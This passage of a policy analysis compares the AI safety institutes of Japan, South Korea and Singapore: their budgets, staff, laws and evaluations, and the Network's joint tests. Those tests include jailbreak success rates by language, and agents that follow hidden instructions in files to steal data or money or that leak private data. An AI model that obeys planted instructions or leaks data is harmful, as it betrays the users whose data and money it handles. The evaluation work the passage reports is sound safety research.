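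In April 2026 the Cabinet Office published a draft roadmap that planned for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The 2028 target is half of Takaichi's figure, and the roadmap has no date for the rest. The first staff it planned to borrow from ministries would also do little work on frontier models. Of these 13 posts, five covered data quality, certification and guidelines for fields such as health care and finance. Three were for administration, three for AI security and national security, and two for work with foreign partners and a survey of how people use AI.

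The institute's supplementary budget rose about 23-fold in a year, to ¥8.8 billion, growing faster than its staff. The British institute started with £100 million, which the Cabinet Office converts to about ¥20 billion. Japan planned to spend its money on testing Japanese-language output, on guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and on research into robots that work alongside people. It also planned to study how to assess frontier models before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

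### Whether guidance can check frontier AI

The most damaging criticism of the institute came from the government's own Cabinet Office, which wrote in the April 2026 paper that the institute could not build evaluation tools or test models itself and relied largely on the work of national laboratories it did not direct. The institute did not analyze whether a model had a hidden backdoor, was designed to malfunction or could steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies. Yet the same paper opens by describing the institute as a public third party that verifies AI's safety from an expert and neutral standpoint.

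The criticism is fair for frontier models. A company can follow the whole evaluation guide without anyone outside the company knowing whether its model can plan a cyberattack. Guidance also works best on companies that want to behave well, and the most capable models come from foreign developers that have little need for Japan's guidance.

Japan's institute was held back less by its lack of legal powers than by having no test facility and too few specialists. The British institute had no legal powers either, but it could offer developers skilled testers and computing power, and it tested unreleased models. Japan has since begun to seek access. In October 2025 its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on AI trends. The Cabinet Office did not list access to unreleased models among the memorandum's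 main points, although it hopes to test new products from companies that sign such agreements.

Japan also has good reason to offer the guidance itself. Most Japanese companies use AI or build it into products, and their mistakes can hurt patients and customers even if someone has tested the underlying model for dangerous abilities. More than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. If Britain and the United States test the frontier models, a small Japanese team could reasonably work on problems they neglect. But Japan then has to rely on its allies to share what they find, including results they may consider secret.

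By 2026 the government no longer seemed content with this division of labour. In the April paper it gave the institute a further mission, to prevent AI incidents that threaten lives, property or national security, and planned tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. In June, only six months after adopting the national plan, it released a draft revision with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. By July the institute had merged its six teams into three, for planning, evaluation and research, and security, though its official role was still to support public and private initiatives.

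Takaichi's government has been more cautious about international commitments. At a meeting in France in November 2026, Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*).

At home, the government began preparing binding rules the same month. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) ("AI Law Review: Government Panel Drafts Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties"). A week later the group had an outline that would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the government if their AI could be misused for cyberattacks, or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.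 The rules would also cover foreign companies, 日本時事新聞 reported.

The 2024 launch text named no harms, so this is a large change in Japan's reasons for its policy. Under the proposal, a company would be penalized only for failing to report or for disobeying an order, not simply for supplying a dangerous model. Much would therefore depend on the officials who read the reports and decide when to issue an order. They would need to judge whether a company's safety measures work, but in April the Cabinet Office had found that the institute could not yet test a model by itself.

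## Korea's case for a research hub that helps companies sell abroad

South Korea's government gave a more commercial reason for its AI Safety Institute than Japan's did. When the institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it supports Korean AI companies "by reducing risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness". Six months earlier, the science minister had presented it as a response to anxiety about AI.

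### From the Seoul summit to the opening

Lee Jong-ho, then minister of science and ICT, announced the institute on 22 May 2024, after the ministers' session of the Seoul summit. He praised innovation by companies such as OpenAI and Google, then added, "But we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society", according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He did not specify the risks or offer evidence of the anxiety. The only concrete measures he mentioned were watermarks for AI-generated content and work on international standards.

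Officials then visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes. By 18 October, when the ministry presented its plan to a government committee on information technology, helping companies had become one of the institute's three goals. The other two were better scientific understanding of AI safety and better policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. At the same meeting, the committee approved a plan to expand the cloud industry, and Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, told members that the next one to two years would decide whether Korea became a leading country in AI.

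The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The institute's three sections cover policy and external cooperation, evaluation, and research. Asia Business Daily reported that the institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Its British counterpart had about 130 by then. The launch release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea’s AI Research Hub* (2024), mentions preparations for a budget but gives no amount.

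The Korean government was more open about extreme dangers than Japan or Canada had been. Its launch release listed "potential loss of control over AI" alongside technical limitations and human misuse. Asia Business Daily's launch report gives autonomous replication, AI weapon systems and superintelligence as examples of loss of control. These dangers defined what the institute would study. When Yoo explained what Korea stood to gain, he spoke of "a leading role in the global AI safety alliance" and of a research hub for the Asia-Pacific region.

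### How safety work is supposed to help exporters

Korea AISI includes "empowering Korean AI companies to enhance their competitiveness and expand globally" in its statement of purpose. Korean companies have to meet foreign governments' safety rules to sell in those countries. A national institute can help by taking part in the international talks where governments settle standards and tests, and by telling companies early what foreign authorities will require. If those authorities accept Korean test results, the companies do not have to repeat the tests.

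Suppose a company in Seoul makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in Germany. The EU AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company will have to assess the risks, check its data and keep records. An institute with expertise in the Act could show the company how to do this while it is still designing the product, when changes are cheaper.

At the launch, Kim promised that there would be "no obstacles when Korean AI companies go global" and said the institute would discuss safety standards with other countries and "present our opinions where possible". He also hoped that parliament would pass Korea's AI law and that it would be compatible with the EU's. A week earlier, in San Francisco, he had talked to European officials about regulatory exemptions for Korean companies entering the EU market, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially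 launches*. The idea was apparently that a company that had complied with Korean law would have less to prove in Europe.

Foreign rules have so far put less pressure on exporters than Kim had reason to expect. The EU already applies its duties for general-purpose models but has postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Korea had little chance to shape the AI Act, which the EU adopted five months before the institute opened. Korea could still influence the technical standards and tests that follow the law.

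Preparing companies is the most realistic part of the plan, because Korea can do it without anyone's permission. However, the institute specialises in testing whether advanced models have dangerous abilities. This is useful to Naver or LG if they offer a large model abroad, but does little for a maker of recruitment software, who needs advice on data, records and human supervision.

Other governments decide whether to accept Korean tests, and Korea does not yet have their acceptance. In an interview with ZDNet Korea in November 2026, Kim still described recognition abroad as a goal. The institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of major countries. Language is one obstacle, because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English. That is a good reason for Korea to run its own tests, but it also makes a test in Korean less useful to a German buyer.

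By autumn 2026 a more ambitious version of the argument had appeared. At a round table held by the newspaper Electronic Times in October, participants including Lee Jin-su, an AI policy official at the science ministry, discussed safety and trust as something that could set Korean AI apart in world markets, beyond what regulation requires. This argument would hold even if no foreign government passed another rule, but it depends on customers preferring tested products, and experiments with labels and certificates give only mixed support for that.

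### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI law on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, the law combines 19 earlier bills, provides for a national AI plan, a national AI committee and the safety institute, and supports industry through research funding, data infrastructure and clusters. The government had set up the institute without legislation, and the law gave it a statutory basis. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the institute's task under the law as researching and analysing safety risks, and cooperation.

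The Act's full title mentions both developing AI and establishing trust. Its stated purpose is to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their lives and strengthen national competitiveness by developing AI soundly and building a basis for trust in it. Lawmakers therefore treated trust and competitiveness as compatible, much as Canada's government did, and did not say which should take priority if the two conflict.

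Korea's law, like the EU's, puts duties on companies whose AI can seriously affect people's safety or rights, and on developers of the most powerful models. Its penalties are much lighter, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Stimson Center judged the government's preparations in 2025 insufficient, so a grace period was reasonable, and it spared small companies from penalties under rules they had had little time to learn. But it did not help the export argument, because a European regulator has less reason to accept compliance with Korean law in place of its own checks if companies face almost no penalty for breaking that law.

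The government's wider plans for AI are mostly about growth. In February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry issued an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 that aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic areas include computing, talent, defence, culture and regulatory innovation, but none is devoted to safety.

The ministry's draft budget for 2027 includes 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust and 6.149 trillion won for models, computing and data, according to 박 (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* ("AI Breaches and Hacking Continue, Yet Safety Budget Trails Performance and Infrastructure 224-fold"). The second amount would be 224 times the first, up from 36 times in 2024. A single purchase of computing servers, at 3.85 trillion won, accounts for much of the gap, and the safety budget would grow by 36 per cent. Still,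 Lee Ju-hee, the member of parliament who obtained the figures, has a point in saying that spending on safety is not keeping up with spending on AI itself.

### How Korean experts saw the risks

A survey from ETRI, the institute's host, gives some idea of Korean expert opinion around the time of the launch. For *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* ("Comparing Korean and Foreign Experts' Views on AGI Safety and Governance Practices"), 정 (2024) asked 96 Korean experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Asked to choose the greatest threat to human survival from five options, 51.0 per cent chose climate change, 27.1 per cent nuclear war and 10.4 per cent AGI. Nearly half (47.9 per cent) expected AGI to bring more benefit than risk, and 28.1 per cent expected the reverse.

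These experts still saw losing control of AI as a danger. When 정 asked why AGI might be risky, it was the most common answer, with 20.7 per cent of responses, ahead of disinformation with 13.5 per cent.

정 also asked whether AGI developers should adopt various safety practices and compared the answers with those of foreign experts. The foreign scores appear to come from a 2023 survey with 51 respondents by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

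| AGI developers should … | Korean experts | Foreign experts |
|---|---|---|
| test their models for dangerous capabilities | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| assess risks before release | 1.64 | 1.90 |
| commission outside audits of powerful models | 0.91 | 1.80 |
| have a substantial share of staff work on safety | 0.33 | 1.69 |
| increase the scale of training only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 |
| not release models far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 |

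Korean experts agreed with foreign experts that developers should test models, but were much less willing to slow developers down. An institute that evaluates models but has no power to stop them suits those views well.

The survey cannot have been a reason for creating the institute, since ETRI published it on 31 December 2024, five weeks after the institute opened. Many people in the foreign sample also worked on AI safety or governance and were likely to favour strict practices, so some of the difference between the two groups may reflect profession rather than nationality.

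### What the institute has tested and published

The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the test topics, but not the results, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) ("An End to Evaluations in the Dark"). The only results already public were for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao, which the ministry had announced in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Both of those models dated from mid-2024, so the comparison shows little about how Kanana would do against its current competitors.

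In June 2026 the institute published its first report with detailed results, on a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. The report replaced the models' names with letters. Kim then promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company concerned refused. The institute also issues a regular forecast report. For the fourth, in May 2026, its researchers analysed three months of news about AI and found that "governance" was the most central term. This analysis may help officials follow the debate, but not evaluate a model.

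Much of the institute's newer work is on security. Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that institutes elsewhere were moving from theoretical threats to malicious use of AI. Korea AISI's evaluation page, *AI Safety Assessment*, gives as examples the two severe risks from the Seoul ministers' statement, help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. In January 2026 about 30 of the institute's researchers met 11 American officials and scientists in Pangyo for four days to discuss how AI changes the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026), "Workshop Update"). By that autumn the institute was testing Korean and foreign models for cyber and national-security risks and for the behaviour of autonomous agents, according to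 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* ("AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too: A Visit to Korea's AI Safety Testing Ground").

The Korean institute had only six people testing AI models in September 2026. A seventh member of its evaluation section worked on law and norms. The testers had five servers with AI chips, two of them rented. The institute's budget for the year was 8.9 billion won, against about 121.6 billion for the British institute. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* ("Major Countries Step Up AI Risk Checks While Korea Has Only Six Evaluators") (김, 2026) reports these figures from data that Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament, obtained from the ministry and the institute. Lee's office doubted that the equipment was enough to test the largest models properly.

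Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that none of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release, and that Korea had no legal channel for getting early access. The ministry defended itself by saying that hardly any government publishes its evaluations of commercial models, and that Korea had done so with Kanana. This defence doesn't address the timing. Publishing a result after release informs users, but it is too late for the developer to fix a dangerous model before anyone can misuse it.

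Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed cooperation agreements with the ministry or the institute between April and June 2026. OpenAI's agreement covers shared methods for evaluating high-risk areas and joint tests in Korean. These agreements may lead to early access to models, but in November Kim said access was still a problem to solve. He said companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test their models, so Korea would have to obtain it through diplomacy and regulation.

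In the same interview he said the institute's main achievements in its first two years were evaluating the models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, working with Singapore on testing agents, and taking part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use. None of these is a foreign sale or approval, and no company is publicly known to have entered a foreign market because of the institute's work, though two years is a short time to show such a result.

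Kim has also suggested a role for Korea that has little to do with exports. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their best models, so a third country might inspect them, and he would like it to be Korea. He acknowledged that this was still a hope, and that Korea would first need frontier AI and better evaluators of its own (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, "Korea Aims to Become a 'Third-Party Evaluator' of AI Risks").

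### Whether one body can help companies and judge them

The institute's closeness to industry was deliberate. At the launch, 24 organisations, including Samsung, Naver, LG and Kakao, joined its AI Safety Consortium and agreed to cooperate on research, evaluation and policy. Kim said they would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. The institute therefore tests models from companies that are also its research partners. Its parent ministry funds the programme to build Korean models, supervises the institute that tests them and enforces the AI Basic Act.

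The government responds that the institute does not judge companies as a regulator does. Kim called it "not a regulatory body but a collaborative organization" at the launch, and in November 2026 he repeated that it neither approves nor stops releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. As in Japan, the practical argument for this arrangement is that companies may be more open with an adviser than with an inspector.

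But evidence can be biased too, even if someone else makes the decision. ZDNet Korea reported that some in the industry believed the institute had withheld its results partly because they would have shown how far Korean models trailed the leading foreign ones. If so, the wish to help Korean companies had already affected what the public could learn about safety. The cooperative approach had not persuaded developers to hand over unreleased models either, although that is supposed to be its main advantage.

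Lee Jeong-heon wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute has legal independence and controls its own budget and hiring. According to ZDNet Korea, it has limited control over both because it is part of ETRI. Independence would help it recruit and resist pressure from the ministry. But the conflict would remain as long as the institute's stated purpose includes helping companies expand abroad. Kim plans for specialised private firms to carry out many of the evaluations while the institute helps them reach international standards. If developers pay those firms, they will have a similar reason to be lenient.

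The export argument is a reason for the institute to be strict. A Korean test result is valuable abroad only if a bad model would have failed the test, and foreign authorities can judge this best when the institute publishes failures as well as successes. Under Kim's policy of June 2026, however, a company can refuse to let the institute publish its results.

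## Singapore's case for common tests, and what joint testing found

Singapore also wants its AI tests to be recognised abroad, and it was funding the work before it had an AI safety institute. In 2021 the communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced S$50 million over five years for "digital trust", meaning people's confidence in digital platforms and the organisations behind them. The reasons were commercial. According to OpenGov Asia's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million to Bolster Digital Trust Capabilities*, the government expected the global market for digital trust to grow exponentially and wanted to extend the country's strength "as a trusted hub into the digital realm".

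### A grant older than the institute

Teo launched the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) on 1 June 2022. The National Research Foundation shares the cost with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes Singapore's digital industry and regulates its telecoms companies. IMDA's launch release, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), lists four tasks for the centre: doing research, turning it into products, letting companies try new ways of sharing data, and training 100 researchers. The release's first example of a trust technology is software that analyses data while keeping it private. EDB, the government's investment agency, said the centre would also develop ways to test and audit AI products.

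The grant began on 1 October 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so fears about advanced AI cannot explain the original spending. IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, the day ministers met in Seoul (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The government then had to justify only a new title and some new duties, which was much easier than justifying the S$50 million grant. The title suited the centre, since testing AI was already part of its job, and the designation gave Singapore a body to represent it in the network that governments had just agreed to build.

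In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute gets any of this money. Singapore AISI's *About Us* page still mentions only the S$50 million grant, which will last until the autumn of 2027 if its five years run from October 2022.

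### The official reason and the business reason

Singapore says it created the institute to address "gaps in global AI safety science" by building on the country's experience in testing AI. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas: testing methods, safe design and deployment, AI-generated content, and governance. The institute is also meant to give the government scientific advice on its AI rules.

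This reason suits a small country, because Singapore can help work out how to test the most capable models without building them or having power over the companies that do. But "gaps" is a vague word, and the early research list was also loosely defined. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists work on harmful output, watermarks and automated attacks on models, along with a project to give language models specialist knowledge of particular fields. That project would make the models more useful, but it is not obviously safety research.

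The business reason remained after the centre became an institute. On its website, the institute says its objectives align with the centre's, which include helping industry go digital and strengthening Singapore's "status as a trusted hub in the digital economy". If buyers abroad accept tests designed in Singapore, companies have another reason to develop and check their products there. Singapore would also have a testing industry with services to sell.

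### AI Verify and the assurance pilot

Singapore had begun to build that industry in 2022 with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit for companies that want to show they use AI responsibly. Ten companies tried an early version. A company runs the technical tests itself through a guided interface, without handing its system to the government, and also checks its own procedures against the framework. The original tests cover whether a system treats groups fairly, whether it copes with unexpected input, and which factors drive its decisions. The company can show the results to its managers, business partners and customers.

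A bank, for example, could use AI Verify to check a model that scores loan applications. The results might help it answer a customer's questions, but because the bank chose the system and ran the tests itself, a sceptical customer may want someone else to repeat them.

Teo announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brings in outside testers, at the Paris summit in February 2025. The pilot covers finished applications that use generative AI, according to CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards*. For example, a specialist firm might test how a company's chatbot handles customer service. The company learns about faults in its product, and the government learns what a standard for such tests should contain. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that the ministry also wanted the pilot to expand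 the market for independent testing in Singapore and abroad.

Outside testing is more credible than in-house testing, but two testing firms have to reach similar results before a buyer can treat their reports as equivalent. Singapore and its partners in the International Network have examined this problem in joint tests.

### The first trial: three institutes and one model

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, to find out whether they could run the same test and get the same result. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The institutes used these benchmarks knowing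 that leading models already scored near the top of them.

At first they could not, as International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports.

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was more than six points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and a program then picks the answer out of the text. The text can stop before the answer if the length limit is too low, and the program can mark a correct answer as wrong if it looks in the wrong place. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to these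 two settings. After they corrected the settings, about one more answer in sixteen counted as right, although the model had not changed.

The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The F1 score, which measures how much of the right answer the model gives and how little else it adds, was over nine points higher in the American test than in the British one. A buyer who saw only those two scores could think they came from different models. No team had made a mistake; the American result is closer to what the model can do with help, and the British result is closer to what an ordinary user might get.

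The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The institutes concluded that they should agree on methods before testing and work with native speakers.

### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore led the next exercise in the months before the Paris summit, and shared the lead in writing up the first results with Japan and the United Kingdom. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Korea also participated. The United States, which had helped lead the first trial, did not take part.

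*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on the models, and a third model marked the answers. People who knew each language then marked the same answers, and the human marks took precedence.

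The human markers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, so a tester cannot predict a score in another language by subtracting a few points from the English score.

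Translation could change a result. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound more innocent and affected the answer. In another case, a model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score largely measured its English replies to Telugu prompts.

A perfectly translated prompt can still test the wrong thing in another country. One copyright prompt involved T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian markers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a request that might be illegal elsewhere was harmless there. Common tests of what models should refuse have to account for such differences, which can largely be ignored in tests of what models know.

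### How the choice of grader changes a score

Japan's results depended heavily on who marked the answers. Its institute compared the AI judge with human markers on 400 answers from each model, all to Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
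| Acceptable, according to the AI judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Acceptable, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |

Suppose a hospital will buy only a model that gives acceptable answers at least 85 per cent of the time. Model 1 would pass if the AI judge marked its answers but fail if people marked the same answers. Model 2 would pass either way, but its lead over Model 1 is 7.5 points when the AI judge does the marking and almost 13 when people do.

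The AI judge often accepted answers because they included a warning. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a man he named. The model explained what the test would require, mentioned legal and ethical concerns, and suggested consulting a professional. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

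Of these 800 answers, people rejected every one that the AI judge rejected, so the judge's only mistakes were accepting answers that people rejected. An institute short of staff could therefore have people check only the answers the judge accepts, though that would still leave most of the work to people. This pattern may not hold for other languages, since the judge marked some harmless Kiswahili answers as unsafe.

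Human marking can be inconsistent too. Most languages had few markers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. A French marker and an English marker disagreed about two similar answers on disabling copyright protection, because only the French marker thought the details were specific enough to act on. The markers could also see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it and made it look more accurate than it was.

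### The third exercise: AI agents

In 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as email, a web browser or a database. Nine members took part, again without the United States, and divided the work into two strands. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group involved an ordinary risk, such as an email meant for one of several people with the same name. The tools were simulated,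 so the agents could not do real damage.

On average, the agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks. Both figures are far below the scores in the language exercise, but the tests and models differed, so the difference in scores is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it mixes safety with skill. An agent passes a malicious task by refusing it, but fails a harmless task if it refuses or cannot finish. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. In Farsi, both agents resisted hidden instructions better than in English, probably because they were worse at following them. A government could mistake that result for evidence of good safeguards. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

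Translation was harder than before because the institutes also had to translate parts of the tools' code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the mismatch could cause the agent to fail. AI judges were also less reliable. The better of the two disagreed with human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as legitimate.

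The British institute led the strand on cyberattacks, running the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. They used two open models and two sets of hacking puzzles, with 119 puzzles in all. Each agent tried every puzzle ten times. The teams first agreed on a common set-up, then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results.

Most changes made little difference. The agents did about as well when the teams reworded the instructions. Removing a tool also had little effect, because the agents usually found a way around it. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 2.5 million hardly helped. One model did worse when the teams made its output more random. The choice of puzzles mattered most, as the agents solved well over half of one set and about a tenth of the other.

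This is the most encouraging result for common testing, because small differences between laboratories need not ruin a comparison if they all start from the same set-up. But the teams also found faults in the puzzles, and institutes that all use a faulty test may agree closely on a wrong answer. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Others needed internet access that the test computer did not provide.

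### The same agents in Singapore and Korea

Singapore and Korea then tested whether AI agents would leak private data while doing ordinary office work, for example by sending information to someone who should not see it. This test comes closer to what a foreign buyer needs to know. Each institute gave the same three models the same everyday tasks in its own test environment, with no attacks or harmful requests. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) described the first results in January.

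In the first round, each institute ran each of the 11 scenarios ten times with each model. TinyFish's *Agents That Complete the Task Can Still Leak* reports the share of runs in which the agent did the job correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Model | Singapore's test | Korea's test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% |
| B | 14% | 3% |
| C | 2% | 0% |

Model A did five times as well in Singapore as in Korea. The gap came from differences in the test environments and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and guides its steps. A buyer who saw only Singapore's figure might think the agent usable with some supervision, while one who saw only Korea's would probably reject it.

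Yet both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, so someone could have relied on either test to choose between them. Neither test was a reliable way to decide whether the best model was safe enough. Most safety decisions require that kind of judgment, because a rule or contract usually sets a minimum standard.

The agents also leaked data when they had explicit instructions on how to handle it. In Singapore, Model A handled the data safely in 57 per cent of runs, and often kept information safe but got the task wrong. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) published a fuller study in June, with 12 tasks in areas such as customer support and software operations. No agent was fully correct and safe on all 12.

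To make the marking less subjective, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions on correctness and safety for an AI judge to check in each task, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*. Deciding whether an agent sent a file to a particular address leaves the judge less room for interpretation than deciding whether it behaved safely. Even when detailed conditions make two markers agree, an agent may still behave differently in different environments.

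### What the Network has agreed so far

In July 2026 the Network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), issued its first common guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for independent testers who run existing tests and mark the answers automatically. It addresses many of the problems from the joint exercises. Under this guidance, testers should record the exact version of a model and all the settings, check an AI judge's marks against those of people, run each test several times, and look for faults in the test itself. They should mark all answers the same way, but may give different models different instructions when measuring the best each can do.

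The guidance reflects Singapore's influence. It recommends Moonshot, the country's open-source testing software, alongside the British tool Inspect, and refers testers to IMDA's guide to testing applications built on language models. Although the guidance is not binding, this is a gain for a country that wants to be a centre for AI testing.

The guidance does not cover the hardest cases, which are tests of agents or safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people to do harm, and the interpretation of results. A government that received a foreign test report would need the most help with interpretation. The members had discussed a common template for reports, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records no agreement on how flexible it should be. The United States called the consensus "preliminary" in February 2026 and promised to keep advocating for American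 interests in the Network, according to NIST (2026).

Singapore has also tried to influence which questions researchers take up. It hosts an international meeting of scientists, known as the Singapore Consensus, that sets priorities for AI safety research. The 2026 edition has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. Setting research priorities fits the official reason for creating the institute because it is a way to identify gaps in the science.

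The work on agents also fits the business reason. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a paper that Singapore's institute wrote for the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, on how to test whole AI systems and not only the models inside them. Companies buy whole systems, so a bank, for example, needs to know what its chatbot will do with the bank's own data, tools and instructions. The test with Korea suggests that testing the model alone would not show this. The Network's next topic for common guidance is agents.

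### Whether one country can rely on another's test

The interoperability argument holds only if different institutes get about the same result from the same test, and if that result means the same thing under another country's laws and in its language.

The exercises give limited support to the first condition. On the mathematics test, three institutes' scores ended up within two points of one another, but only after their experts had met every week, exchanged code and read the model's answers together. A hospital that receives a report from abroad can't do this. On the agent test, Singapore's and Korea's results stayed far apart even though the two had planned the test together. The second condition is harder to meet, since safeguards vary by language and a request can be illegal in one country and harmless in another.

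The published results would be of little use to a buyer anyway, because after the first trial the institutes hid which model had received which score. This was reasonable, since they wanted to improve their methods rather than rank products, but a company cannot use an anonymous score to avoid a second test.

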